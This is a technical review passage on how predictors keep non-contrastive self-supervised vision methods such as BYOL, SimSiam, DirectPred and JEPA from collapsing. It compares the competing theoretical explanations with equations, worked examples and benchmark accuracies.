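In the linear model, a run can collapse because the predictor starts with the wrong weights, and misalignment between the predictor and the embeddings can grow before it disappears. Tian and colleagues avoided both problems with DirectPred, which calculates a linear predictor from the embeddings at every step instead of training it with gradients. On ImageNet, it works about as well as BYOL's standard predictor. Later methods that use quite different formulas also work, so DirectPred's success confirms less of the theory than it first seems to.

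### How DirectPred works

DirectPred gives its linear predictor, from the start, the two properties that the theory predicts for a trained one. The predictor has the same eigenvectors as the correlation matrix of its inputs, and its eigenvalues $p_j$ are proportional to the square roots of that matrix's eigenvalues $s_j$. For each batch, DirectPred does the following.

1. Compute the embeddings $f$ that enter the predictor and average $ff^\top$ over the batch.
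2. Update a moving average, $\hat F \leftarrow \rho\hat F+(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{batch}}[ff^\top]$, with $\rho = 0.3$ in the best runs.
3. Find the eigenvectors $u_j$ and eigenvalues $s_j$ of $\hat F$.
4. Set $p_j = \sqrt{s_j}+\epsilon\max_i s_i$ and build the predictor $W_p = \sum_j p_j\,u_ju_j^\top$.
5. Take the usual gradient step on the encoder and update the EMA target.

Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates and

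$$\hat F = \begin{pmatrix}0.52 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.52\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors point along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.04. Their square roots are 1 and 0.2, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the predictor's eigenvalues become 1.1 and 0.3:

$$W_p = \begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The small boost $\epsilon$ matters most for the weak direction. The encoder's update in each direction contains the factor $p_j$, so raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the weak direction learn faster. On STL-10, a boost of 0.1 raised accuracy after 100 epochs from 76.77% to 77.86%, while a boost of 0.5 lowered it to 75.06%.

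### Results on ImageNet and STL-10

Tian and colleagues compared DirectPred on ImageNet with two predictors that BYOL trains by gradient descent.

| Predictor | 60 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| DirectPred | 64.4% | 72.4% |
| Trained, linear | 59.4% | 69.9% |
| Trained, two layers (BYOL's default) | 64.7% | 72.5% |

They suggest that the two-layer predictor does well because its 4,096 hidden units start in so many directions that some are already nearly aligned, whereas a trained linear predictor can get stuck.

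Other groups, however, got better results from a trained linear predictor. *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports 68.6% for it after 100 epochs and 68.5% for DirectPred. *The Edge of Orthogonality* (Richemond, Tam and colleagues, 2023) reports 71.5% for the trained predictor after 300 epochs. Much of DirectPred's original 2.5-point lead may therefore come from a weak baseline.

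The gap on STL-10 is larger. This table shows the best accuracy up to each point in training.

| Predictor | 100 epochs | 300 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectPred | 77.86% | 78.77% | 78.86% |
| DirectPred every fifth batch, gradient steps between | 77.54% | 79.90% | 80.28% |
| Trained, linear | 75.06% | 75.25% | 75.25% |

Mixing in gradient steps helps in longer runs and avoids most of the eigenvector calculations. Tian and colleagues think these steps may correct errors in the estimate $\hat F$. On CIFAR-10, all three predictors were within 0.3 points of each other after 500 epochs.

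### Why the least-squares predictor fails

The BYOL and SimSiam papers both suggest that the predictor should stay close to its optimum, so a simpler method would be to solve directly for the linear predictor with the smallest squared error. Tian and colleagues tried this on STL-10 and got 40.67% accuracy after 100 epochs, against 74% to 75% for a trained linear predictor. Mixing in gradient steps lowered accuracy further, to about 35%, which it did not do with DirectPred.

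The two-weight model shows what goes wrong with the plain squared distance. With weight decay, the encoder weight changes at the rate

$$\dot w = pw(c-ap)-\eta w .$$

The least-squares predictor, $p = c/a$, makes the first term zero. Only weight decay is left, so the encoder shrinks. DirectPred without the boost instead sets $p = w$, the balanced curve of the previous section, which leaves an error that can make the encoder grow. Tian and colleagues similarly argue that an encoder can't grow if its predictor adapts too fast.

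But the experiments rescaled embeddings to unit length, so the encoder's overall size should matter much less. The linear model suggests another explanation. If the data and the augmentations are the same in all directions, the least-squares predictor multiplies every direction by the same number, $c/a$. After rescaling, this is equivalent to having no predictor, and BYOL and SimSiam collapse without one. In real images, views agree better in some directions than in others, so the equivalence is only approximate. This might explain why accuracy fell to 40% and not to the chance level of 10% on STL-10.

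Richemond and colleagues propose a numerical cause. The least-squares formula inverts the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and early in training that matrix may be so close to singular that the inverse is unstable. Tian and colleagues regularised their calculation, which should have limited this problem, but no experiment distinguishes between the three explanations.

### Subtracting a constant from the eigenvalues

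A predictor trained without weight decay keeps a constant $c_j = s_j-p_j^2$. Tian and colleagues imitated this by replacing DirectPred's square root with $p_j = \sqrt{\max(s_j-c_j,\,0)}$. Small negative constants did little harm. With a positive constant, accuracy in one setting averaged 46.57%, with a standard deviation of 18 points across runs, compared with 76.77% for the unmodified formula.

In the two-eigenvalue example, subtracting 0.05 makes the weak direction's value negative, so the formula sets its $p_j$ to zero. The encoder then gets no gradient in that direction, and weight decay shrinks the direction, which keeps $s_j$ below the constant. Adding 0.05 instead gives $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$, the same value as with the boost.

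In the previous section, where the predictor was trained, a positive $c_j$ kept a direction from collapsing. A trained predictor can reach zero and move away again because its gradient is positive there, whereas the computed predictor has no gradient and stays at zero. Consistent with this, taking a gradient step on every other batch raised accuracy with positive constants to about 75%.

### DirectCopy and weight decay as a threshold

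Wang and colleagues generalised DirectPred to a family called DirectSet, which raises the correlation matrix to a power $q$:

$$W_p = \frac{\hat F^{\,q}}{\|\hat F^{\,q}\|}+\epsilon I .$$

DirectPred corresponds to $q = 1/2$. With $q = 1$, the predictor is a rescaled copy of the correlation matrix plus a boost, so computing all the eigenvectors is unnecessary. This version, DirectCopy, reached 68.8% on ImageNet after 100 epochs, 0.3 points more than DirectPred, and 82.95% on STL-10 after 500 epochs, about four points more.

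Wang and colleagues also used DirectSet to study which features survive training. In their linear model, images vary equally in every direction, with $c = 1$, but augmentation adds variance $\sigma^2$ only in some directions. Each direction follows the two-weight equation with $a = 1+\sigma^2$ and a computed $p$:

$$\dot w = w\big[p(1-ap)-\eta\big],\qquad p = |w|^{2q}.$$

As in the previous section, a direction shrinks to zero from any starting point if weight decay $\eta$ exceeds $1/(4a)$, and here this holds for any $q$. Weight decay therefore limits how much a feature can vary between views and still survive. Directions vanish if $\sigma^2$ is above 1.5 at $\eta = 0.1$, or above 0.25 at $\eta = 0.2$. Directions that augmentation leaves unchanged survive if $\eta$ is below 0.25 and $w$ starts large enough.

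This can make a later task easier to learn. Wang and colleagues prove that if the labels depend only on $r$ surviving directions out of $d$, the number of labelled examples needed for linear regression is proportional to $r$ on the embeddings and to $d$ on the raw inputs. The result assumes that augmentation never changes anything relevant to the label. If augmentation changes colour, the same threshold could remove information needed for a task that depends on colour.

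In their experiments with DirectCopy, accuracy peaked at moderate weight decay, as predicted. On STL-10 after 300 epochs, it was 78.53% without weight decay, 82.01% at 0.0004 and 58.53% at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, heavier weight decay also left fewer large eigenvalues in the correlation matrix. The more specific prediction is that the lost directions are the ones that vary most between views, but neither measurement shows this.

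The choice of $q$ involves a trade-off between how large $w$ ends up and how small it can start without collapsing, which can't be seen in the accuracy figures. With $a = 1.5$ and $\eta = 0.05$, $w$ escapes collapse under DirectPred if it starts above 0.054, and it ends at 0.612. Under DirectCopy, $w$ ends higher, at 0.782, but must start above 0.233.

The boost can remove this disadvantage. With a boost of 0.06, so that $p = w^2+0.06$, every run with a positive starting point escapes collapse and $w$ ends at 0.743. But if the boost exceeds 0.612, every run collapses. A very large boost makes the predictor close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which after rescaling is close to having no predictor. On STL-10, DirectCopy reached 82.01% accuracy after 300 epochs with a boost of 0.2, but only 31.10% with a boost of 1.

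### IsoLoss and the speed of weak directions

DirectPred still depends on an EMA target, as the theory predicts for symmetric predictors. *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL* (Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke, 2022) traced this dependence to the factor $p_j$ in the encoder's update, which acts as a separate learning rate for each direction. When views differ little, the embedding in direction $j$ grows at a relative rate of about $p_j(1-p_j)$. This rate is 0.25 for a direction with $p_j = 0.5$ but only 0.0475 for one with $p_j = 0.05$, even though the second is further from $p_j = 1$, where growth stops.

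Their remedy, IsoLoss, removes the factor by moving the stop-gradient. For embeddings $z_1$ and $z_2$ of two views, the version for squared distance is

$$L_{\text{iso}} = \tfrac12\big\|z_1-\mathrm{sg}[\,z_2+z_1-W_pz_1\,]\big\|^2 .$$

The two copies of $z_1$ cancel in the loss, so its value is still $\tfrac12\|W_pz_1-z_2\|^2$. But the gradient with respect to $z_1$ is now $W_pz_1-z_2$, without the extra factor of $W_p$. The relative growth rate becomes $1-p_j$, which is 0.95 for the weak direction, 20 times the previous rate.

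In the two-weight model, computing the predictor also removes the collapsed solution's basin of attraction. The encoder weight then follows $\dot w = w(c-ap)-\eta w$, so a very small weight grows whenever $\eta$ is less than $c$.

Halvagal and colleagues tested a version for cosine similarity with a ResNet-18 on four image collections. TinyImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Method | EMA target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet |
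|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectPred | Yes | 92.0% | 66.6% | 88.8% | 40.1% |
| DirectPred | No | 12.1% | 1.6% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| IsoLoss | Yes | 91.5% | 69.0% | 89.0% | 44.8% |
| IsoLoss | No | 91.5% | 64.3% | 87.4% | 40.4% |

Without an EMA target, DirectPred fell to about chance, while IsoLoss lost at most five points. Increasing weight decay left DirectPred with fewer directions in use, whereas it made all of them smaller under IsoLoss. IsoLoss speeds up learning in weak directions and largely removes the need for an EMA, which supports the idea that the EMA helps by protecting those directions. Ordinary SimSiam, with its trained nonlinear predictor, scored within about two points of IsoLoss without an EMA on all four datasets.

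### Predictors based on orthogonality

Richemond and colleagues start from the least-squares predictor that failed for Tian and colleagues. If the rows of $Z$ are a batch's embeddings and the rows of $Z'$ the targets, this predictor outputs

$$Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top Z' .$$

The matrix in front of $Z'$ is an orthogonal projection that keeps the part of the targets a linear predictor can reproduce from the embeddings and discards the rest. From this, the paper argues that the predictor is also close to an orthogonal projection, one that keeps some directions of the embedding space and removes the others.

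This step does not follow from the algebra. The projection in the formula acts across the images in a batch and can only multiply a direction by 0 or 1, while the predictor acts across the coordinates of an embedding and can also multiply by values such as 0.5 or 0.9. Measurements support the step better than the algebra does. After rescaling, the eigenvalues of a linear predictor trained on ImageNet moved towards 0 or 1, with more of them near 1 as training went on.

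To avoid the unstable inverse, they proposed four predictors that need only matrix multiplications:

- The NE predictor replaces the inverse with the approximation $2I-Z^\top Z$.
- The Visser predictor approaches the square root of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ by repeating $P \leftarrow P+\mu(\Sigma-P^2)$ with a small step $\mu$, starting from a large multiple of the identity.
- The Newton–Schulz predictor reaches the same square root in fewer steps. A variant applies it twice to get a fourth root.
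- The Stiefel predictor approximates $(\Sigma^\top\Sigma)^{-1/2}\Sigma^\top$, a standard formula for turning a matrix into an orthogonal one.

The formulas are easier to compare in the earlier example, where embeddings have variance 1 in one direction and 0.04 in the other. Each predictor multiplies the strong direction by 1, up to an overall scale. The table lists the factor for the weak direction before any boost, assuming for NE that the targets equal the embeddings. The accuracies are Richemond and colleagues' results after 100 epochs on ImageNet, where a trained linear predictor scored 67.6%.

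| Predictor | Weak direction multiplied by | Accuracy without boost | Best accuracy with boosts of 0.15 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectCopy | 0.04 | 20.9% | 67.5% |
| NE | 0.08 | 61.2% | 68.5% |
| Newton–Schulz | 0.20 | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| Visser | Above 0.20 | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Newton–Schulz twice | 0.45 | 66.8% | 68.8% |
| Stiefel, nine steps | 0.94 | 66.7% | 68.8% |

Without a boost, the formulas that nearly ignore weak directions do worst. DirectCopy needs only a small boost, since Wang and colleagues got their 68.8% with 0.01. The boost hardly changes the Visser predictor, probably because its iteration starts from the identity and, if stopped early, leaves the weak directions larger than their exact square roots.

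For the Stiefel predictor, $\Sigma$ is symmetric, so if the embeddings vary in every direction, the exact formula gives the identity matrix, which is the same as having no predictor. The method can differ from having no predictor only because nine steps are too few for directions with very low variance. By the same calculation as in the table, a direction with variance 0.001 is multiplied by only about 0.04 instead of 1. The success of the Stiefel predictor is therefore poor evidence that the ideal predictor is exactly orthogonal.

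Richemond and colleagues also argue that the EMA target helps keep the predictor close to orthogonal. In their runs, a faster-moving target left the trained predictor further from the nearest orthogonal matrix. However, SimSiam avoids collapse without a moving average, so an EMA target is not required in general.

### How much does a working recipe confirm?

DirectPred avoids collapse without training the predictor by gradient descent. Its results also show that a deep network can learn good embeddings when its predictor is forced to share eigenvectors with the correlation matrix, which supports the alignment part of the theory.

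The square root has much less support. Wang and colleagues tried four values of $q$ and found that all of them trained.

| Power $q$ | STL-10, 300 epochs | CIFAR-10, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 76.82% | 87.82% |
| 1/2 (DirectPred) | 77.83% | 88.32% |
| 1 (DirectCopy) | 82.01% | 89.17% |
| 2 | 80.90% | 88.60% |

The balanced curve, $q = 1/2$, came third on both datasets, which suggests that it is not essential. Wang and colleagues' own analysis does not predict the ranking either, since it implies that $q = 2$ should produce stronger features than $q = 1$, but accuracy was lower with $q = 2$. The successful formulas share only a loose property, which is that they multiply strong directions by more than very weak ones without cutting the weak ones off. Several theories could lead to a predictor with that property.

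The failures are more informative, because they show that a better predictor does not always make a better encoder. The linear model explains the problems with least squares, a subtracted constant and an excessive boost, but only qualitatively. Its explanations also mostly concern plain squared distance, while the experiments on real images mostly used rescaled embeddings.

These methods also offer limited practical gains. The best of Richemond and colleagues' predictors reached 72.2% on ImageNet after 300 epochs and DirectPred reached 72.4%, both just below the 72.5% of BYOL's ordinary two-layer predictor. It is unclear whether anyone still uses computed predictors in 2025 and 2026. The V-JEPA runs by Ponce and colleagues and the two-encoder experiments by Sabby and colleagues, both from 2025, used trained predictors. A computed matrix would also be hard to use in a JEPA that must predict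 different hidden regions from the same visible input, because the matrix gives the same output whichever region is hidden.

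## What other explanations of non-collapse have been proposed, and do they agree?

The linear theory explains non-collapse through the predictor's eigenvalues. Several other explanations, which largely restate one another, identify an implicit effect in the embeddings' gradient that keeps the embeddings of different images apart. A nonlinear analysis from 2022 and a small mathematical model from 2026 make more distinctive claims, some of which conflict with other results.

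### A push away from the mean embedding

Zhang and colleagues split each unit-length embedding into a centre, which is the average embedding over the batch, and a residual, which is the embedding minus the centre. In complete collapse, every embedding equals the centre and the residuals are zero.

They then compare SimSiam with the version that has a predictor on both sides, which collapses. The target in that version is the other view's prediction, $P_b$, while SimSiam's is the other view's embedding, $Z_b$. Whatever prevents collapse must therefore lie in the difference, $Z_b-P_b$. They train on CIFAR-100 with only part of this difference in the gradient.

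| Part of the difference kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Centre and residual | 66.62% |
| Residual only | 66.15% |
| Centre only | 48.08% |
| Neither | 1% |

Either part prevents complete collapse, but the residual accounts for nearly all of the accuracy.

The centre part works because the average prediction is about twice as large as the average embedding in the same direction, so subtracting the prediction pushes embeddings away from their mean. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the predictor with a single trained bias vector added to every embedding. SimSiam still reached 49.82%, compared with 66.9% for the usual predictor. The bias pointed almost exactly along the mean (cosine similarity 0.99).

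An example shows why a bias helps. Suppose an embedding has a component of 0.6 along the mean and 0.8 along its residual, and another view reproduces 75% of the residual on average. The average target is then $(0.6, 0.6)$. Without a predictor, the gradient turns the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$ towards this target, and so towards the mean. A bias of 0.2 along the mean changes the prediction to $(0.8, 0.8)$, which points in the same direction as the target, so the average gradient on the encoder is zero. A bias treats all residual directions alike, but a single trained matrix, which reached 64.82%, can treat them separately.

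Jha, Blaschko and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Common Stability Mechanism Behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* that contrastive methods, BYOL, SimSiam and several others all avoid collapse by keeping the mean embedding close to zero. For unit-length embeddings, this rules out a constant output, whose mean would have length one. Dimensional collapse is still possible, because embeddings split equally between two opposite points also have a mean of zero.

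Jha and colleagues' argument for SimSiam assumes that the predictor reproduces the other view's previous embedding almost perfectly. The loss then roughly measures how far the mean embedding moved in one step, so training should keep the mean near its starting value, which they take to be about zero. But small movements can add up over thousands of steps. Their argument for BYOL has a larger gap. It relies on the slow change of the EMA target, and the loss they differentiate leaves out the predictor, but BYOL fails without its predictor even with an EMA target.

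### Decorrelation and variance

The residual part must do something other than reduce the mean. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it decorrelates the embedding's coordinates, so that they carry different information. To test whether decorrelation can counter collapse, they trained SimSiam for five epochs, then shrank the residuals by training for one epoch with the plain matching loss. When they switched to a loss that penalised only correlations, the residuals recovered quickly. The recovery shows that decorrelation can reverse collapse, but it doesn't show that SimSiam relies on decorrelation.

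Liu, Suganuma and Okatani, in *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles* (2022), reach a similar conclusion by extending Tian and colleagues' linear analysis. They argue that updating the predictor and the embeddings jointly imposes an implicit constraint that favours decorrelated features. On ImageNet, they measured how far the features' correlation matrix was from the identity matrix, which has no correlations between coordinates. The distance fell during training for BYOL and SimSiam, as it did for Barlow Twins and VICReg, whose losses penalise correlations.

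They also removed the stop-gradient, standardised the features and added the derived constraint to the loss. The resulting method performed comparably to BYOL and SimSiam. The constraint can therefore replace the stop-gradient, but it may not work in the same way. Avoiding collapse could also cause the correlations to fall, rather than the other way round.

Halvagal and colleagues focus on variance, which is how much embeddings differ between images in each direction. They analyse the predictor that DirectPred computes and find that both the squared-distance loss and the cosine loss implicitly regulate variance. Each direction evolves independently under the squared-distance loss, but the directions affect one another under the cosine loss because scaling a vector to unit length divides every component by the vector's length.

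We can see the difference in a simplified case where both views have the same embedding and DirectPred uses no boost. Direction $j$ has variance $s_j$ and predictor eigenvalue $p_j = \sqrt{s_j}$. If we replace each squared component by its average, the relative growth rates are proportional to

$$p_j(1-p_j)\ \text{ for squared distance},\qquad p_j(\bar p-p_j)\ \text{ for cosine},$$
$$\text{where}\quad \bar p = \frac{\sum_k p_k^2s_k}{\sum_k p_ks_k}$$

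is a weighted average of the predictor's eigenvalues. Take two directions with $p = 0.8$ and $p = 0.4$. With squared distance, both grow towards 1. With cosine similarity, $\bar p$ is 0.76, so the stronger direction shrinks while the weaker one grows. The cosine loss evens out the variances without setting their overall size.

In both cases a direction with $p_j = 0$ stays at zero, so the effect protects weak directions but can't restore any that are already lost. The analysis is for a computed linear predictor, whereas BYOL and SimSiam normally train a nonlinear one.

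### Past embeddings as hidden negative examples

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Siamese Self-Supervised Learning via A Unified Gradient Framework*, compare the gradients of different methods instead of their losses. In each method they find a positive term, which pulls an embedding $u_1$ towards another view's embedding $u_2$, and a negative term, which pushes it away from other embeddings. For BYOL with DirectPred's predictor $W$, the gradient is proportional to

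$$-W^\top u_2+\lambda Fu_1,\qquad Fu_1 = \sum_v\rho_v\,(v\cdot u_1)\,v .$$

Here $v$ runs over past embeddings, $\rho_v$ is the weight of each in the moving average, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Gradient descent subtracts each past embedding in proportion to its similarity to $u_1$. BYOL's loss never compares different images, but the predictor's weights store the correlation matrix $F$ of past embeddings, so information about other images enters the gradient.

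This formula also connects the earlier accounts. If $o$ is the mean embedding and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, then $F = oo^\top+\Sigma$, and the negative term becomes

$$Fu_1 = (o\cdot u_1)\,o+\Sigma u_1 .$$

The first part pushes embeddings away from their mean, as in Zhang and colleagues' account of the centre. The second pushes hardest against directions in which embeddings already vary a lot, which reduces redundancy and evens out the variances. So with this kind of linear predictor, the push away from the mean, decorrelation, variance regulation and hidden negative examples largely describe the same effect.

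Tao and colleagues also trained the methods on ImageNet for 100 epochs under matched conditions, all with an EMA target. BYOL reached 70.3% accuracy, Barlow Twins 69.0%, and SimCLR, MoCo and VICReg 70.0% each. Removing the EMA target lowered accuracy by about two points in a simplified version of each family, which is more than the difference between most of the losses.

They then simplified BYOL's gradient by replacing $W$ in the positive term with the identity matrix and fixing $\lambda$ at 100. The result, UniGrad, has no predictor and also reached 70.3%. However, UniGrad follows the gradient of a loss that penalises collapse directly:

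$$-\cos(u_1,u_2)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_v\rho_v\cos^2(u_1,v).$$

If the weights $\rho_v$ add up to one, a constant encoder has a loss of $-1+50 = 49$. Embeddings that spread evenly over 256 dimensions and match perfectly between views have a loss of about $-0.8$. UniGrad's success shows that the negative term is enough to prevent collapse, but the original puzzle doesn't arise for UniGrad because collapse is no longer optimal.

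### How strong features help weak ones

A linear encoder can't show how separate neurons come to respond to different features. In *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Wen and Li (2022) prove results about a small nonlinear network with a trained predictor. They mainly study dimensional collapse. Complete collapse cannot occur in their setting because batch normalisation on the output forces every coordinate to vary.

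Each artificial image consists of patches and contains one of two features, a strong one or a weak one. The feature appears in several patches, and the rest contain noise. One view keeps a random half of the patches, and the other view keeps the remaining half. The feature can therefore help match the views, but the noise is independent between them.

The encoder has two neurons, each of which sums the cubes of its responses to the patches. The predictor adds a multiple of each neuron's output to the other's. These multiples start at zero, so the predictor starts as the identity matrix, and they are the only part of the predictor that training changes.

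Without the predictor, both neurons learn the strong feature and their outputs become almost perfectly correlated. With a trained predictor, one neuron learns the strong feature and the other learns the weak one, so their correlation is close to zero. Both results hold with high probability when the data have many dimensions. Both solutions come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss, so minimizing the loss does not by itself favor the useful one.

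Wen and Li divide training with a predictor into four phases.

1. One neuron learns the strong feature first, because that feature has the larger gradient.
2. The predictor adds this neuron's output to the other neuron's prediction. The second neuron then has less need to learn the strong feature itself, which they call the substitution effect.
3. The borrowed strong feature speeds up the second neuron's learning of the weak feature, which they call the acceleration effect.
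4. Once the neurons have learned both features, the predictor returns to the identity matrix.

The substitution effect is easy to understand, but the acceleration effect is more surprising. A simplified calculation for the second neuron shows both. Suppose its response has size $a$ for the strong feature, $b$ for the weak feature and noise variance $\sigma^2$. The first neuron responds to the strong feature without noise, and the predictor adds an amount $e$ of that response. With output normalisation and a stop-gradient, the second neuron's responses change at rates proportional to

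$$\text{strong: } a\sigma^2-eb^2,\qquad \text{weak: } b\,[\sigma^2+e(a+e)].$$

The amount $e$ enters the prediction the same way as $a$, so it also starts to grow. As $e$ grows, the first rate falls and the second gains a positive term. The amount $e$ stops growing at $a\sigma^2/b^2$, a value that falls as $b$ grows. This explains why the predictor first moves away from the identity matrix and later returns to it.

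The next table uses $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and, where there is a predictor, $e = 0.1$.

| Training procedure | Growth rate, strong feature | Growth rate, weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient, no predictor | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Stop-gradient and predictor | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Predictor, no stop-gradient | 0.93 | 0.24 |

Without the stop-gradient, the second neuron also receives a gradient through the target. The prediction contains more of the strong feature than the target does, so this gradient makes the second neuron learn more of that feature. The term that speeds up learning of the weak feature comes from output normalisation, which divides the prediction by its size. This agrees with Wen and Li's conclusion that acceleration requires both the stop-gradient and output normalisation. The calculation leaves out the cubic response, which further favours whichever feature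 is already stronger.

Their experiments on real images support part of this account. One linear predictor started as the identity, and only its off-diagonal entries were trained. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, it performed about as well as the usual predictors, and its off-diagonal entries grew and then shrank. Keeping the predictor fixed at the identity gave much worse results.

Wen and Li take this as evidence against explaining non-collapse by eigenspace alignment at the end of training. The identity matrix shares eigenvectors with every correlation matrix, so we can't tell from alignment alone whether a predictor has returned to the identity or never left it. This is a good objection to using the final alignment as an explanation, but a weaker one to the linear theory as a whole, which also describes how the predictor's eigenvalues change during training.

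### Collapse caused by inconsistent samples

Most of these theories assume that training without safeguards collapses and explain what prevents collapse. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, also ask what causes it. Their model has no network. Training directly moves an embedding $u$ for each sample and an embedding $v_i$ for the label of each class $i$ to minimise the squared distance between each sample's embedding and its label's embedding.

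If every sample has a single label, each class moves independently and the labels normally stay apart. Yao and colleagues then add frustration, their term for samples that the model cannot assign consistently, by requiring a fraction $r$ of the samples to match every label at once. In image training, a crop that shows only sky could have a similar effect, because it could come from many photographs.

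These shared samples settle at the average label $\bar v$. Since each label settles at the average of its samples,

$$v_i = (1-r)v_i+r\bar v ,$$

which is possible only if every label equals $\bar v$. Frustration therefore leads to complete collapse, but slowly. Ordinary samples approach their labels at a rate $\gamma$, while the labels approach each other at a rate of about $\gamma r$. If 5% of samples are frustrated, collapse is about 20 times slower than fitting.

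Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks with learned label embeddings on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training accuracy rose and then fell, even though the loss kept decreasing.

Adding a linear predictor $W$ and a stop-gradient changes where training can settle. Each sample now predicts its label through $W$, and each label predicts its samples through the same matrix. If $W$ has no zero eigenvalues, the resting points satisfy

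$$W^2v_i = (1-r)v_i+r\bar v .$$

In directions where $W^2$ has eigenvalue 1, the labels must all coincide, but where the eigenvalue is $1-r$, they can differ as long as they average to zero. With 10% frustrated samples, the predictor scales these directions by a factor of magnitude $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$. The predictor shrinks the prediction, so the embeddings don't have to shrink, much as with the best predictor in the two-weight model.

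Without the stop-gradient, labels could differ in a single direction only if

$$\left(\frac{2W}{1+W^2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The left side never exceeds 1 and the right side exceeds 1 whenever $r$ is positive, so the only resting points are collapsed. In simulations with the stop-gradient, most eigenvalues of $W^2$ ended close to 1 or $1-r$, but some fell to about zero, which the analysis excludes.

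Yao and colleagues then tested a linear teacher–student model. The teacher is a fixed linear rule that separates 64-dimensional data into two classes. The student is a linear encoder that maps each input to five dimensions and learns to match it to its label's embedding. To create frustration, they moved some inputs to the centre of the opposite class without changing their labels. More frustration made the two label embeddings approach each other faster. With a predictor and stop-gradient, the embeddings stayed apart and accuracy approached $1-r$, the fraction of inputs still consistent with their labels.

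This experiment also shows that frustration, defined as inconsistent samples, is not the only cause of collapse. Even with $r = 0$, a linear map cannot send every input exactly to its label. Without the stop-gradient, the student's embeddings slowly shrank, as the linear theory predicts whenever some error remains.

As in the linear theory, there are both collapsed and useful resting points, so the analysis does not show which kind training will reach. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that random batches can occasionally push a run into collapse, and their model leaves out weight decay, which can also cause collapse.

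### Guided stop-gradient: a test without a predictor

If the predictor matters only because it changes the gradient, another way of changing the gradient should also work. Byeongchan Lee and Sehyun Lee (2023) describe one in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*. Their method takes two views of each of two images and finds the closest pair of views across the images. Each view in that pair receives the gradient and moves towards the other view of its own image, which serves as a fixed target. SimSiam and BYOL with this method avoided collapse even without a predictor.

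The running example with single numbers shows how this can work. Let one image have views 1 and 2, and the other have views $-1$ and $-2$. The encoder multiplies each view by a positive weight $w$ and there is no predictor. The closest views of different images are 1 and $-1$, so their targets are $2w$ and $-2w$. For the first image, the derivative of the squared-distance loss is

$$(w-2w)\cdot1 = -w ,$$

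and the second image gives the same result. The encoder's weight therefore grows. If each view served equally often as the target, as in ordinary SimSiam without a predictor, the average derivative would be $+\tfrac12w$ and the weight would shrink.

This result rules out the general claim that every stop-gradient method needs a predictor. It fits the gradient-based accounts well, since the choice of target supplies the missing repulsion between images. But it does not show that an ordinary predictor works this way, because guided stop-gradient explicitly compares different images when it chooses the target, and BYOL and SimSiam do not.

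### Where the accounts really disagree

| Account | Main assumptions | What the predictor does | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Unit-length embeddings; gradient split into two parts | Pushes away from the mean and decorrelates | A bias alone prevents complete collapse |
| Jha and colleagues | Fast, nearly perfect predictor | Keeps the mean close to its starting value | Controlling the mean is enough |
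| Liu and colleagues | Similar to the linear theory | Helps impose a decorrelation constraint | The constraint can replace the stop-gradient |
| Halvagal and colleagues | Computed linear predictor | Regulates variance | Directions interact under cosine loss but not squared distance |
| Tao and colleagues | Computed linear predictor | Stores past embeddings as negative examples | The predictor is unnecessary if the gradient includes those embeddings |
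| Wen and Li | Two features, two neurons, normalised output | Lets one neuron borrow another's strong feature | The predictor leaves the identity and later returns |
| Yao and colleagues | Freely moving embeddings, linear predictor | Absorbs the shrinkage that frustration causes | Without frustration, embeddings stay apart even without a stop-gradient |

The explanations disagree about whether controlling the mean is enough. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that controlling the mean prevents complete collapse but leaves accuracy far below normal. It also shows that the residual part alone can prevent collapse, which contradicts the idea that every method depends on controlling the mean directly.

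The theories also make different assumptions about how fast the predictor learns. Jha and colleagues' argument requires a predictor that learns quickly, while Wen and Li's theorem assumes that it learns more slowly than the encoder, although they conjecture that equal rates would also work. BYOL without an EMA target needs a faster predictor, which favours the first assumption. SimSiam works when both learn at the same rate, so neither assumption holds for every successful method.

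Wen and Li also argue that the predictor must become asymmetric, so that the neuron that learns first can help the other more than it is helped in return. Their predictors stayed asymmetric on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but DirectPred works with a symmetric predictor, so asymmetry isn't always necessary. They also warn that a symmetric predictor may neglect weak features. This claim has more support, since DirectCopy did badly on ImageNet without a boost for weak directions.

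## Which features does this kind of training learn first?

An encoder that avoids collapse can still keep the wrong information. *Predictive Closure* (2026) points out that a JEPA's objective does not specify which features of the input the embedding should contain, even when the loss includes an anti-collapse term. The predictor adjusts to whatever the encoder keeps.

*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of which features stop-gradient training keeps. It uses "JEPA" for the whole family that includes BYOL and SimSiam, and compares this family with the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides part of the data and trains an encoder and decoder to reconstruct it. An MAE has to output the missing data, so a constant encoder is a poor solution. In the paper's model, an MAE first learns the features that vary most strongly together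 in the two views. A JEPA also favours features that can be predicted well in one view from the other, and may learn these first even if they vary together less strongly.

### Covariance and influence

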